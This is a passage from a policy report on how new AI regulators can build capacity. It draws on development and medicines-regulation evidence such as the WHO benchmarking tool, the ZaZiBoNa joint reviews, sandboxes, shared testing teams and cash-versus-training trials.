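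Philipp Krause of the Overseas Development Institute made a similar objection in *Of Institutions and Butterflies* (2013), arguing that copying is not necessarily bad and that function may follow form. There is some support for this in the EU, where an Irish regulator with a legal mandate but no AI experts is closer to running a case than an Austrian service desk with no mandate. Form becomes a problem when it reduces the pressure to make the institution work, so it is useful to ask whether anybody will notice if a newly named authority does nothing for the next two years.

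### Solving local problems in short cycles

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock instead propose "problem-driven iterative adaptation". Reformers start from a problem that local officials have chosen and care about, not from a foreign solution. They try small changes, check the results every few weeks and keep what works. Senior officials have to let them depart from the usual rules, and the people who will carry out the change take part from the start, so that the reform does not depend on one champion.

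An AI authority might find that complaints about hiring software wait four months before anyone asks a company for documents. In the first fortnight, two inspectors trace ten complaints and find that six were waiting for a lawyer to approve the letter requesting documents. The lawyer then writes a standard letter that inspectors can send themselves. Two weeks later the letters go out on time, but half the replies contain marketing material instead of useful records, so the inspectors add a list of the exact records they want. After three months the authority has a procedure that its own staff wrote and have already used. A consultant could have delivered a longer manual in the same time, but some of its steps would have assumed a legal department that the authority does not have.

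Andrews tested the idea in *Explaining Positive Deviance in Public Sector Reforms in Development* (2015), using 30 case studies from Princeton University's Innovations for Successful Societies programme. He asked whether successful reforms looked more like problem-driven adaptation or like the conventional story of a strong leader applying a known solution. Most of the evidence favoured adaptation, but he concluded that both routes can work. The test was fairly weak, because Andrews helped invent one of the two theories and the programme mostly writes up reforms that achieved something. Without a fair sample of failures, the case studies can't be used to estimate how often the method fails.

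Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger's *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018) provides more independent support for one part of it, the freedom to adapt. The study used engineers' assessments of 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, such as wells and roads. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more projects, while those with more monitoring and incentives completed fewer. These are correlations, and a ministry may give more freedom to staff who were already good. Digging a well is also easier to judge than supervising an AI company, so an inspector with the same freedom could make mistakes for longer before anyone noticed.

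The evidence for the wider family of politically aware, adaptive methods is weak. Dasandi, Laws and colleagues reviewed it in *What Does the Evidence Tell Us about Thinking and Working Politically in Development Assistance?* (2019) and found that much of it was anecdotal and came from a few success stories, often written by people who had worked on the programmes. A "locally chosen" problem may also be one chosen by whoever is powerful locally. For example, an authority close to its country's AI industry could sincerely decide that its most urgent problem is slow approvals.

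Regulators also have less freedom to experiment than a ministry that builds wells. They must treat similar companies alike, and a company can appeal if the procedure changes halfway through its case. Short cycles therefore suit an authority's internal work, such as sorting complaints or reading technical files, much better than procedures that affect the rights of companies under investigation. Within that limit, the method seems worth trying at new AI authorities despite the thin evidence, because a failed two-week trial uses few resources and they have no proven model to copy.

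### How the WHO grades medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its Global Benchmarking Tool compares every national medicines regulator with the same detailed list of requirements. The version published in 2021 has 268 sub-indicators, covering the regulatory system as a whole and eight more specific functions such as approving medicines, inspecting factories and monitoring side effects. Each sub-indicator belongs to one of four maturity levels:

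| Level | What the regulator has |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some elements of a regulatory system |
| 2 | An evolving system that performs some of the essential functions |
| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system |
| 4 | An advanced system that keeps improving |

A regulator's overall level is that of its weakest function. An agency that reviews applications very well but cannot inspect a factory is rated at the level of its inspections, and it cannot raise that rating by improving what it already does well.

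The regulator first grades itself, and a team of outside experts led by the WHO then checks the evidence. Most self-assessments for AI regulators lack this outside check. Each gap becomes a task in an institutional development plan. For example, if the regulator has no written procedure for recalls, the plan might require a draft by March and a trial recall in May, and name an official responsible for both. The WHO and other partners then help with the tasks and check progress.

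Several countries with modest budgets have advanced this way. In 2018, Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3. Ghana followed in 2020, Nigeria in 2022, and Zimbabwe, Rwanda and Senegal in 2024. Singapore became the first country to reach level 4, in 2022. Most regulators are still at level 1 or 2, so the method is slow. The countries that advanced may also have been those whose governments were already determined to improve.

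It is much less clear that a higher level means safer medicines. No study seems to have tracked the quality of medicines on sale in countries that move up and compared it with the quality in similar countries that do not. Such a study would be hard to do from official records, because a regulator that has just opened a good laboratory will find more bad medicines even if no more are on sale. Researchers would have to buy samples from pharmacies and test them independently.

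A good grade also applies only to the products assessed. India's regulator passed the WHO's assessment for vaccines in 2017. Five years later, the WHO linked contaminated cough syrups from an Indian manufacturer to the deaths of 66 children in The Gambia, a link that India's government disputed. The assessment had not covered syrups, so the case does not show that the grade was wrong, but buyers should not assume that such a grade covers everything a country makes. A regulator must reach level 3 to qualify for consideration for the WHO's list of regulators that others can rely on, and the WHO evaluates its actual performance separately.

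A similar benchmark for AI regulators would be useful, particularly the weakest-function rule and the outside check. But a long list of required documents could encourage authorities to adopt procedures only on paper, since a consultant can write 50 that nobody will follow. Assessors could guard against this by asking for closed case files. To earn a point for investigations, an authority would have to show three cases in which its inspectors followed the written procedure, including one in which the company objected. Authorities that have not yet had a case could not reach the higher levels, which is probably right.

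### OBSERVE and its staged version

Kevin Zandermann's OBSERVE framework, in UNESCO's 2025 volume, is a design made specifically for AI supervisors. He argues that they cannot judge a system from its code or documents alone, and must learn to interpret how it behaves where people use it. The name is an acronym for seven elements:

- Observatory units are specialist teams inside the regulator that monitor AI systems and explain what they find.
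- Behavioural monitoring checks systems continuously, where an audit would check them once.
- Stakeholder networks connect supervisors with outside experts, civil society and the people whom AI systems affect.
- Evidence libraries keep a record of precedents, failures and corrections.
- Responsive frameworks replace fixed checklists with rules about outcomes, which the regulator can adapt.
- Values integration builds fairness, accountability and proportionality into everyday supervision.
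- Early warning systems look for new risks and share intelligence across borders.

Few regulators could set up all seven at once, and one that tried would be taking on too much before it had the capacity, a mistake known as premature load bearing. Zandermann therefore suggests setting them up in stages. A new authority names people to lead its oversight of AI and starts a structured library of cases. An authority with moderate capacity adds an observatory unit and stakeholder networks. Only the most advanced authorities use technology to supervise AI systems in real time and lead international coordination.

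This order seems sensible because a case library needs no special software and helps with the weakness that does the most damage when staff leave. A useful entry might record the complaint, the documents the inspector asked for, the legal question, the decision and the reasons for it, and whether the company then changed anything. A new authority has no cases yet, but it can begin with decisions published by other countries' regulators and by its own country's data protection authority. For the warehouse complaint, even five earlier decisions about cameras at work would be a good start.

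The case for replacing checklists is weaker for a new regulator. An experienced supervisor may do better by judging outcomes, but a new inspector with a checklist at least asks every company the same questions. Flexible rules also give a company with good lawyers more room to argue, and without past decisions to refer to, the regulator would have trouble showing that it had treated two companies alike. Starting with checklists and relaxing them where the records show that they miss something would be safer.

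OBSERVE is a proposal that nobody seems to have tested as a whole. Its elements deal more with understanding AI systems than with bringing a case against a company. An observatory might show that a credit-scoring system treats older applicants unfairly, but the authority would still need someone who can issue an order and defend it on appeal.

### Sandboxes as a way to learn

A regulatory sandbox lets inspectors examine real products closely before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, the company and the authority first agree on a plan for the tests. The authority then advises the company on what the law requires and how to reduce the risks, and can suspend the tests if it finds a serious danger that nobody can fix. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what happened and what both sides learned. The company may use the report to help show that it complies, and other authorities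 must take the report "positively into account". As long as the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith, authorities cannot fine it under the Act, though it remains liable for any damage to others.

The authority also benefits from this. An inspector who has spent four months watching engineers correct a biased hiring tool will read the next company's technical file much faster. Each authority must also publish a yearly report on its sandbox, including incidents and lessons, so inspectors elsewhere can learn some of what it learned.

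Evidence that sandboxes work is scarce, and most of it concerns financial technology. Britain opened the first fintech sandbox in 2016, and by 2024 about 70% of EU states had one, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), found that firms that entered Britain's sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms that did not. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it does not show that products became safer or that the regulator learned anything. Policymakers around the world have reported mixed results on whether sandboxes increase competition.

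The companies that join an AI sandbox may also be unrepresentative. A sandbox cannot relax the law, and taking part does not create a legal presumption that the product complies, so a company gains less than it might expect. It must also show its unfinished product to its future inspector. The firms that still apply will tend to be careful ones with a real question about the rules, and an authority that learns mainly from them could form too favourable a view of the market.

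A sandbox draws most heavily on staff time. It gives a few companies intensive help, which has to come from the same specialists the authority needs for investigations. Suppose an authority has six technical staff, and each sandbox company needs a quarter of one person's time for a year. Eight companies would occupy two of the six, and sixteen would occupy four, leaving two to investigate every other AI system in the country. The AI Act makes such a shortage more likely because it requires authorities to keep up with demand for places. Sandbox companies will also call when they need answers, so staff may put off new investigations that nobody is calling about.

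The authority can protect its enforcement work by fixing in advance how many specialists the sandbox may use and making further applicants wait. Rotating inspectors through the sandbox for a few months each spreads the knowledge and keeps them from getting too close to the companies. An inspector who advised a company should not later judge its product, although with six specialists this will sometimes be impossible. The authority can also publish each answer as general guidance, with the company's details removed, so that other firms with the same question do not need a place in the sandbox. For simple questions, an advice desk can help far more small firms than the sandbox can with the same staff.

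The August 2027 deadline for sandboxes falls four months before the first high-risk rules apply, so a new authority would be opening one just as it should be preparing for its first difficult cases. The AI Act also lets a state meet the obligation by joining an existing sandbox that gives its companies equivalent coverage, and for most small authorities that looks like the better choice. They could send one inspector abroad to work in that sandbox and keep the rest at home to write the complaint procedure and test it on the cases they already have.

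## Sharing expertise between regulators

A small authority that joins another country's sandbox uses that country's specialists. It can also share specialists for other work, such as testing models or reading technical files, and pay only part of their cost. But it has to wait its turn, and it still needs someone on its own staff who can use their findings.

### One team for six regulators

Suppose a team that can test AI models costs €750,000 a year. If six regulators share it equally, each pays €125,000. Each also needs a local official, at perhaps €40,000, who sends the team sensible questions and turns its answers into decisions. The total is €165,000 per regulator, or 22% of the cost of a separate team. (These figures are invented.)

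The arrangement works well only if the regulators need the team at different times. Assume that a case occupies the team for a month and that each regulator has two cases a year, which fills the team's calendar. If all six send a case in the same week, the first gets its answer after one month and the last after six. Paying for more teams shortens the queue:

| Arrangement | Yearly cost per regulator | Longest wait if all six ask at once |
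|---|---|---|
| One shared team | €165,000 | 6 months |
| Two shared teams | €290,000 | 3 months |
| Three shared teams | €415,000 | 2 months |
| A separate team for each | €750,000 | 1 month |

AI regulators will often need help at the same time, because developers tend to release a model in many countries at once. If all six regulators are asking about the same model, one investigation can serve them all. Six unrelated cases at once would be harder to handle, and this might happen just after new rules take effect. Members should agree beforehand how to prioritize cases, for example by the danger to the public, with a few guaranteed days for each country. Otherwise, the country that hosts the shared team will probably get the most of its time.

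Cost alone is rarely a good reason for a regulator to build its own team, because at €62,500 for each month of a shared team's time, sharing is cheaper until the regulator needs the team for more than 11 months a year. Speed and local knowledge are better reasons. A regulator that has to suspend a dangerous product over a weekend cannot wait its turn for a shared team, and a foreign team may not speak the language in which a chatbot is giving bad medical advice. It therefore makes sense for regulators to share rare skills that each needs for a few weeks a year, such as testing whether AI models can hack, and to keep their own staff for complaints, emergencies and legal decisions.

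### What sharing demands of the weakest member

Regulators can share expertise in four main ways, which place quite different demands on the member with the fewest resources:

| Arrangement | What happens | What the weakest member needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging information | Members send each other warnings, test methods and past decisions | Permission to handle confidential files, and somebody with time to read them |
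| Dividing up the work | Each member assesses some products on behalf of all | Assessors whose reports the others trust |
| Relying on another regulator | One regulator assesses a product and others use its report | The full report, a law that lets it use the report, and an official who can see where it does not fit local conditions |
| A joint body | Members pay for a common staff | Regular payments, and laws that give effect to the body's findings |

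Dividing up the work with other regulators is the hardest arrangement for a weak regulator, because it has to supply expertise as well as receive it. A regulator that instead relies on another regulator's report must be able to understand it, or it is only copying the other's decision, so reliance is harder than it looks.

### Joint reviews of medicines in southern Africa

In 2013 the medicines regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, which had long backlogs and too few assessors, began to divide up their reviews under the name ZaZiBoNa. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A company submits the same application to at least two countries and pays each one's fee. A coordinator asks one country to write the first assessment and another to review it, and the WHO checks the quality of both. Assessors from the member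 countries discuss the reports at a quarterly meeting and recommend approval or rejection. Each country then makes its own decision. Members kept their fees and their sovereignty, which helped the scheme grow quickly.

A country can take an active part only if it has a registration law and its own staff who can assess medicines and inspect factories. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* counts nine active members among the region's 16 countries. The other seven, which probably need the most help, do not write assessments.

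ZaZiBoNa aims for a median of nine months from the start of the joint assessment to the recommendation, including the time companies take to answer questions. The median was five months in 2014, nine in each of the next three years, 18 in 2018, and nine in the first ten months of 2019. Delays arose partly because some national regulators sent the group's questions to companies late or not at all. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) gives a median of 12 months for all 333 applications by the end of 2021. That was much faster than some members' own procedures, although a few companies said that other members had become just as fast on their own.

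A recommendation from a joint review helps patients only once a country acts on it. Medical Brief's *SADC harmonised medicines regulatory initiative a lesson for Africa* summarises an evaluation by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman of the initiative's first five years. By June 2022 the seven participating regulators had registered 152 of the 235 products assessed in that period. The median wait between recommendation and registration was five months, against a target of three. Some of the other 83 products went unregistered because the joint reviews rejected them or because companies withdrew their applications, as they did with about a quarter of those completed by October 2019. Each recommendation cost $2,768, which is cheap if several countries use it.

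East Africa had a similar problem with medicines. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median time for a joint review there fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. National registration then took another seven months, almost as long as the review. AI regulators could easily end up with the same delay. Six of them might agree in the spring that a hiring tool is biased, and each might still be waiting for its own lawyers in the autumn.

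Many companies also preferred other routes. In the 2022 survey, 10 of 19 applicants had little motivation to use ZaZiBoNa because countries now approved medicines faster by relying on another regulator's approval. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe* found that the joint reviews accounted for only 11% of Zimbabwe's registrations in 2017 and 2019, and 4% in 2018. Makers of new medicines were served worst. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports that none of the companies surveyed received a joint assessment within the official 300-day limit.

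The evidence for ZaZiBoNa is limited because nobody has compared its members with similar countries that reviewed everything alone. Also, two researchers who worked on both papers by Sithole and colleagues were employed by the Zimbabwean regulator that coordinates the scheme. The scheme's most lasting benefit may be the training. Colleagues from other countries check assessors' reports, and the scheme has trained more than 150 regulatory staff. This is similar to having a counterpart work beside a borrowed specialist, except that it continues for years.

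### What South Africa saved by relying on others

South Africa's medicines regulator opened in 2018 with an inherited backlog of about 16,000 applications. A change in the law let it use assessments by trusted regulators abroad, including those of the EU, Switzerland and the United States. Danks, Semete‑Makokotlela and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority*, compared 103 applications that assessors reviewed using a foreign report with 85 that they reviewed in full. The reviews covered manufacturing quality and, for generic medicines, whether they work like the original.

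| Median per application | Full review | Review using a foreign report |
|---|---|---|
| New medicines, hours | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| New medicines, assessors' pay | $2,773 | $636 |
| Generic medicines, hours | 84.7 | 24.6 |
| Generic medicines, assessors' pay | $4,602 | $855 |

Danks and colleagues estimate the total saving at $277,413, but they subtracted the cost of 103 short reviews from the cost of 85 long ones. At the average cost of each kind of review, the saving is closer to $350,000, which is small compared with the regulator's yearly budget of about $21 million. The time saved matters more, because a regulator with few specialists can review three applications in the time it used to spend on one.

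The true difference may be somewhat smaller. The regulator assumed, rather than measured, that its own project staff spent 12 hours on a first review, and these staff worked mainly on the shorter reviews. Products with a foreign approval may also have arrived with better documents. More importantly, the research measured only time and money, so it cannot show whether the shorter reviews missed more faults.

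South African assessors could take the short route only if they had the foreign regulator's complete, unredacted report. AI regulators will find such reports hard to obtain, because full test reports may contain trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. A country could require developers to hand over any full test report they have already given to another government. A developer might leave a small market in response, but it would be less willing to leave six countries that made the same demand together.

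### Joint bodies in aviation

In aviation, groups of countries have set up regional safety oversight organisations, which employ inspectors and other experts to help national authorities supervise airlines and airports. In an EU-funded draft report on the African organisations, *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan*, Konzali, Foillard and Zizi (2025) found that many governments did not pay what they had promised. The central African organisation asked each of its six members for €100,000, and only two paid. The southern African one had a single expert in most of its fields, so one resignation could end its work in a field.

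A dedicated charge can replace these contributions only if someone collects it. In 2018 West African ministers set a safety charge of 260 CFA francs, about €0.40, on each international passenger. The rules for collecting it had still not appeared by early 2025. The agency meant to receive the money, founded in 2013, was not yet operating either, and a temporary unit inside the regional commission did its work.

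Some of these organisations also lack authority. One that covers 18 countries writes rules that each member has to copy into national law, and only the most advanced members do so. Fourteen of the 18 also belong to a second organisation with overlapping duties, and the two organisations needed a separate agreement on who would supervise what. Konzali and colleagues note that when a regional body borrows its experts from member states, it can add to the burden on the authorities it was supposed to relieve.

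Aviation safety across Africa improved over the decade, but so many donors and programmes were involved that nobody can tell how much the regional organisations contributed. The report recommends that governments strengthen the existing organisations before merging any.

Joint bodies can operate with more money and a firmer legal basis. EASA, the EU's aviation agency, explains in *Regional Safety Oversight Organisations (RSOOs)* that it carries out tasks member states have transferred to the EU, and that it also serves Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. The eastern Caribbean states went further and gave almost all their safety functions to a single authority, though Ratajczyk, in a legal study of such bodies, calls delegation on this scale exceptional.

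The new African Medicines Agency has weaker powers than its European counterpart. It gives scientific opinions, and each country decides what to do with them, whereas the European agency's central approvals bind every EU state (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026, *The African Medicines Agency*). According to *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health*, 32 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the African agency's treaty by early 2026, and its joint reviews and inspections were still at an early or pilot stage.

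A joint AI team should therefore secure its funding before it hires anyone, perhaps through a fee on developers that one office collects for all members. Governments that want to keep the final decision could still promise to act on the team's findings within 60 days or publish their reasons for not doing so. That would address the delays that have weakened joint reviews of medicines in southern and East Africa.

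### What AI regulators share so far

AI regulators have mostly exchanged information. Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), founded in 2020, brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. It opened a pilot AI and Digital Hub for innovators in April 2024, and DRCF (2025) announced an £800,000 government grant for a digital library of the four regulators' rules. Both projects help companies understand regulation, but neither gives small regulators outside the forum access to a specialist who can interpret test reports.

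The Alan Turing Institute identified this gap in its 2022 study of common capacity. Staff at British regulators said that existing forums covered only part of the regulatory landscape and lacked secure funding. The institute proposed a politically independent, voluntary hub that would train regulators' staff, build shared AI tools and help regulators share specialists. No such hub seems to have opened, although the institute later produced the self-assessment tool. A voluntary hub would suit small regulators best, but it would depend on larger ones to lend it staff.

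UNESCO has set up a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities for discussion and joint problem-solving. UNESCO says that similar networks in Europe have helped authorities prepare faster, but gives no measurements. A simple measure would be how many times an authority changed its handling of a case because of something it learned from another member.

In the EU, national authorities can also ask members of the scientific panel for help, possibly for a fee, and the AI Act provides for EU testing facilities that can examine systems for them. This is similar to the shared team in the example, except that 27 countries and the AI Office may be waiting for help. The Commission should publish how many national requests it receives and how long it takes to answer them, because an answer is of little use to an authority after the case has closed.

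The international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024, with members including Britain, the United States, the EU, Singapore and Kenya. Besides exchanging documents, its members have tested the same models together, in one exercise across ten languages that included Swahili and Telugu. These exercises are meant to improve test methods, so a regulator deciding whether to approve or ban a particular product would still need a separate assessment of it.

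Any exchange also depends on what members can contribute, and a country that doesn't collect reports of AI failures has none of its own to share. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed public information from 24 countries up to the end of August. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions, but fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

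### Countries that depend on foreign assessments

Most countries will never be the first to test an advanced model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how lower-income countries depend on AI systems built by companies elsewhere, often with data that poorly fits local conditions. Trained specialists leave these countries for better pay, and wealthy countries write most of the rules. About 13 African countries had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025, but having a strategy does not give a country the ability to test models.

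Under-resourced regulators have strong reasons to rely on test results from larger ones. A developer can offer exactly the same model in Nairobi and London, so if British testers find that the model can write working malware, that finding holds in Kenya too. Medicines are less uniform, since two factories can make the same tablet to different standards. A regulator with two specialists would also probably test the model less well than a large institute, and the testing would leave them no time for other work.

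Critics can reply that many harms depend on where and how people use a system. A safeguard that blocks a request in English may let the same request through in Amharic, and a foreign institute may never test for this. Okolo and Raji explain that the EU's AI Act ranks risks by level, from minimal to unacceptable, while the African Union's 2024 AI strategy groups them by the kind of harm. The strategy includes harms that a foreign report on hacking and biological weapons does not cover, such as electronic waste, data centres' demand for water, unemployment, and the loss of local knowledge and cultural identity.

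Whoever pays for shared experts has some control over what they examine. In African aviation, donors mostly fund workshops, training and tools, and seldom the regional organisations' running costs, so an organisation can hold many events but have very few inspectors. For AI, a foreign foundation might pay for tests of catastrophic risks while the member countries are more worried about phone scams that use cloned voices. The foundation's concern may be reasonable, but members would learn little about scams from those tests.

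Replacing donors with fees only partly solves this. Danks and colleagues report that Uganda's government deliberately moved its medicines regulator from donor money to fees, which now supply 98% of the regulator's income. But companies that pay for reviews also choose which products to submit. In research cited by Niyibizi and colleagues, 28% of essential medicines were unregistered in Kenya, 40% in Uganda and 50% in Tanzania, while most registered products were not essential medicines. An AI developer might likewise pay for a review of its chatbot in English but never in Luganda. A regional team should therefore reserve some of its time for questions that the members choose, whoever funds it.

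Relying on another regulator's report also spreads its mistakes. Suppose a leading institute misses a fault 10% of the time, while each of six small regulators would miss it half the time. Each regulator is much safer using the institute's report than testing alone. But if the six tested separately and shared their findings, all of them would miss the fault only 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶), though this would take six full assessments.

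They could do slightly better for much less money. If all six rely on the institute's report and each adds a short local check that catches 30% of faults, everyone misses the fault 1.2% of the time (0.1 × 0.7⁶). This assumes their errors are unrelated, which would not be true if the local officials repeated the institute's published tests. The officials should instead test what the institute left out, such as the country's main languages, how local clinics and banks use the model, and the frauds the police already see. An official who costs €40,000 a year could do much of this without a specialist team and send the results to the other five countries the same day.

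## Direct funding compared with other support

A regulator that shares a testing team still has to pay the local official who uses the team's findings, and courses, guides and borrowed experts don't cover that salary. Many small developers are in a similar position. A donor or government could fund these regulators and developers directly, so anyone planning another kind of support should ask whether it would achieve more than giving them the same amount of money.

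### Why money might do more, or less

Recipients usually know their own needs better than a donor does. A developer whose engineers can already run hacking tests may urgently need better control over who can copy its model, and a free testing course would waste a week of their time. In the World Bank's evaluation of training for officials, the most common reason that courses changed little was that they had little to do with the trainee's main work. A recipient spending a grant is less likely to choose irrelevant training. A donor can also transfer money within days, and the money can pay for staff time, which guides, courses and consultants all use up.

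But the recipient may divert the money, often without breaking any rule. Suppose a developer plans to spend £200,000 of its own on safety next year and receives a £300,000 safety grant. It pays for the planned work with the grant and moves its own £200,000 to product development. Its accounts will show £300,000 of safety spending, but the grant has added only £100,000. A regulator can lose the benefit of a grant in the same way if its ministry cuts its ordinary budget after a donor starts funding it.

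Even money that does go to extra safety work may buy little, because there are so few experts to hire. At the EU AI Office, slow procedures and the citizenship rule keep out specialists whom a bigger budget could not bring in. Like vouchers for testing, grants can also push up prices. Suppose small developers buy 40 safety tests a year at £50,000 each, and grants let them spend another £1 million. If the testers can manage only four more tests, the price rises to about £68,000 and each additional test has cost the donor £250,000. (These figures are invented.)

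The shortage of experts also limits support other than direct funding when that support depends on their time, because an evaluator on loan to one developer is unavailable to others. Support can avoid this limit by training new testers or by providing something many developers can use at once, such as test software.

### The comparison at equal cost

A fair comparison gives both options the same budget. Let *m* be the share of a grant that becomes extra safety work, and *M* the effect of each pound of that work. Let *k* be the share of a budget for in-kind support (help other than money) that remains after delivery costs such as travel and administration, and *K* the effect of each pound that remains. Money does more if

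*mM* > *kK*

which is the same as *M*/*K* > *k*/*m*.

As an illustration, take a budget of £1 million. If 30% of a grant would become extra safety work, it pays for £300,000 of such work. If 60% of in-kind support remains after delivery costs, the recipient gets £600,000 of help. The recipient's safety pound then has to be more than twice as effective for the grant to do more. Other shares give different thresholds:

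| Share of the grant that becomes extra safety work | Threshold if 60% of in-kind support remains | Threshold if 80% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0 times as effective | 2.7 times |
| 60% | 1.0 times | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 0.7 times | 0.9 times |

Differences in effectiveness can easily exceed these thresholds. A consultant who teaches the wrong subject achieves nothing, however cheap the training, so a grant that pays for any useful work would do better. If a guide costs £20,000 to write and helps 50 developers, dividing that money among them instead would almost certainly do less good, since £400 each would buy hardly anything.

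### Cash against training in Rwanda

Researchers can test this trade-off by randomly giving some people a service and others its cost in cash. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety, but McIntosh and Zeitlin (2020) did it for job training in Rwanda in *Using Household Grants to Benchmark the Cost Effectiveness*. They studied 1,848 poor and underemployed young people, with an average income of about $190 a year, who had signed up for a USAID-funded training programme. Public lotteries decided who got training, cash, both or neither.

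The programme offered ten weeks on basic work skills, ten on starting a business and ten on a trade such as tailoring, sometimes followed by an apprenticeship. The nonprofit GiveDirectly sent the cash by mobile phone, in four amounts from $317 to $750, and let people spend it as they liked.

It was difficult to make the costs equal. The researchers had expected the training to cost over $450 a person, but it came to $388 for each participant, or $332 for each person offered a place, because about 15% did not take it up. For $332, GiveDirectly could have delivered $255, so even cash lost 23% to delivery costs. No grant in the experiment was that small, so the researchers estimated its effect by extending the trend among the larger ones. They surveyed the participants 18 months after the start, about 14 months after the cash arrived:

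| Compared with people who got neither | Training | Cash of equal cost | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a job | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
| Productive work per week | About 3 hours more | About 5 hours more | Too close to tell |
| Monthly income | No clear change | About double | Cash |
| Productive assets, such as tools | More than double | Almost four times as much | Cash |
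| Savings | About double | About double | Too close to tell |
| Business knowledge | Much better | No clear change | Training |

Cash did better than training on most of the outcomes that mattered to participants. Training did better only on a test of business knowledge, which the researchers had based on the course. The larger grants did not achieve noticeably more than the smaller ones, which makes the $255 estimate more believable. But in an earlier Rwandan study by the same researchers, grants averaging $84 did much less than large ones, so grants below a certain size probably aren't useful.

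People who received both programmes worked only about 2.5 more hours a week. Training alone added 3.4 hours and a medium-sized grant alone added 7.2, for a sum of 10.6. The shortfall is evidence against the model that multiplies an organisation's inputs, under which raising two inputs together should help more than the sum of their separate gains. Skills and money may have partly replaced each other for these participants, or people with both may have felt less need to work. A funder who wants to combine a grant with a course for small developers should therefore first test whether the combination is worth paying for.

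Cash's lead at 18 months did not last. McIntosh and Zeitlin (2022), in *Skills and Liquidity Barriers to Youth Employment*, traced 98.6% of the participants after three and a half years. About half of the earlier benefit remained, and at equal cost the two programmes no longer had distinguishable effects, except that training was still slightly better for business knowledge. Cash had led people to start more businesses than training had, but roughly a third of the businesses started with cash had stopped operating, and those started after training lasted better. Rwanda imposed three strict Covid lockdowns in the two years before the survey, so the benefits might have faded less in normal times.

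### How far Rwanda is from AI safety

The trial tested whether people spend money well on themselves. If a participant bought a sewing machine, a goat or better food, the grant had worked, because the aim was to make participants better off. An AI developer that spends a grant on whatever benefits it most will probably improve its product, and a donor who wanted safer models would consider that a failure. The success of cash in Rwanda is therefore most relevant to recipients who already share the donor's goals. A regulator with a clear duty and an unfilled post may share them, but a company hurrying to release a model often doesn't.

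The grants were also very large for their recipients. Even $255 was more than a year's income, and a grant of that relative size to a small AI company would be millions of dollars. A typical safety grant would change such a company's situation much less.

The result on knowledge may be more relevant. None of the four grant sizes improved people's business knowledge, although the money could have paid for lessons. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know its tests are poor is unlikely to spend a grant on better ones.

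A funder could copy the design for AI. It might recruit 126 companies that train or modify models and split them into three equal groups. One would receive consulting, another would receive the full cost of that consulting in cash, and the third would receive nothing until the trial ends. A year later, outside examiners who do not know which support a company received would give its staff a set of test records with planted faults. If 30% of companies passed with one kind of support and 60% with the other, groups of 42 would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At £50,000 per company, support for the two supported groups would cost £4.2 million. The funder should also vary the size of the grants, as the researchers did in Rwanda, because nobody will know exactly what the consulting costs until the consulting is over.

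The funder might find it harder to recruit 126 willing companies than to raise the money. It would probably have to include many companies that only adapt other developers' models, and their needs differ from those of companies that train their own.

### More inspections at an Indian regulator

Regulators that receive more money often spend it on more inspections. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat to test the effect of extra inspections. They doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator normally decides which plants to inspect, but it could not choose which ones received the extra inspections.

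The extra inspections raised compliance with the pollution limits only slightly, and they found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual inspections did. When the regulator chose its own targets, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten visits. The worst polluters were therefore already getting attention, and many of the extra visits went to plants with smaller problems or none. The auditor experiment had shown that this regulator seldom punished small violations severely, so most of these visits would have had few consequences for the plant.

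Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. But paying for twice as many inspections chosen by the regulator would not necessarily have doubled the effect, because it had already visited the plants it suspected most. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

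This is stronger evidence against one condition that funders attach to money than against funding itself. If a ministry paid an AI authority to inspect 200 products a year, drawn at random from a register, most of the inspections would be of harmless chatbots. The same money might do more if spent on finding out where to look, such as through a complaints line or a quick automated test of every new model. A few random inspections are still worthwhile, because a regulator can use them to check whether it suspects the right companies. In California, random safety inspections did reduce injuries, perhaps because ordinary workplaces there had hazards that an inspector could order the firm to fix.

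### Britain's £10 million

The purpose of a fund can change between the announcement and the first grant. In February 2024, the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* announced £10 million to prepare and train regulators for AI's risks and opportunities. The money might, for example, buy new technical tools for examining AI systems. A later written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, said the government was still designing a way to allocate the money. The government expected to open the fund that summer and distribute it over two financial years, ending with 2025/26. A new government then took office after the July 2024 general election.

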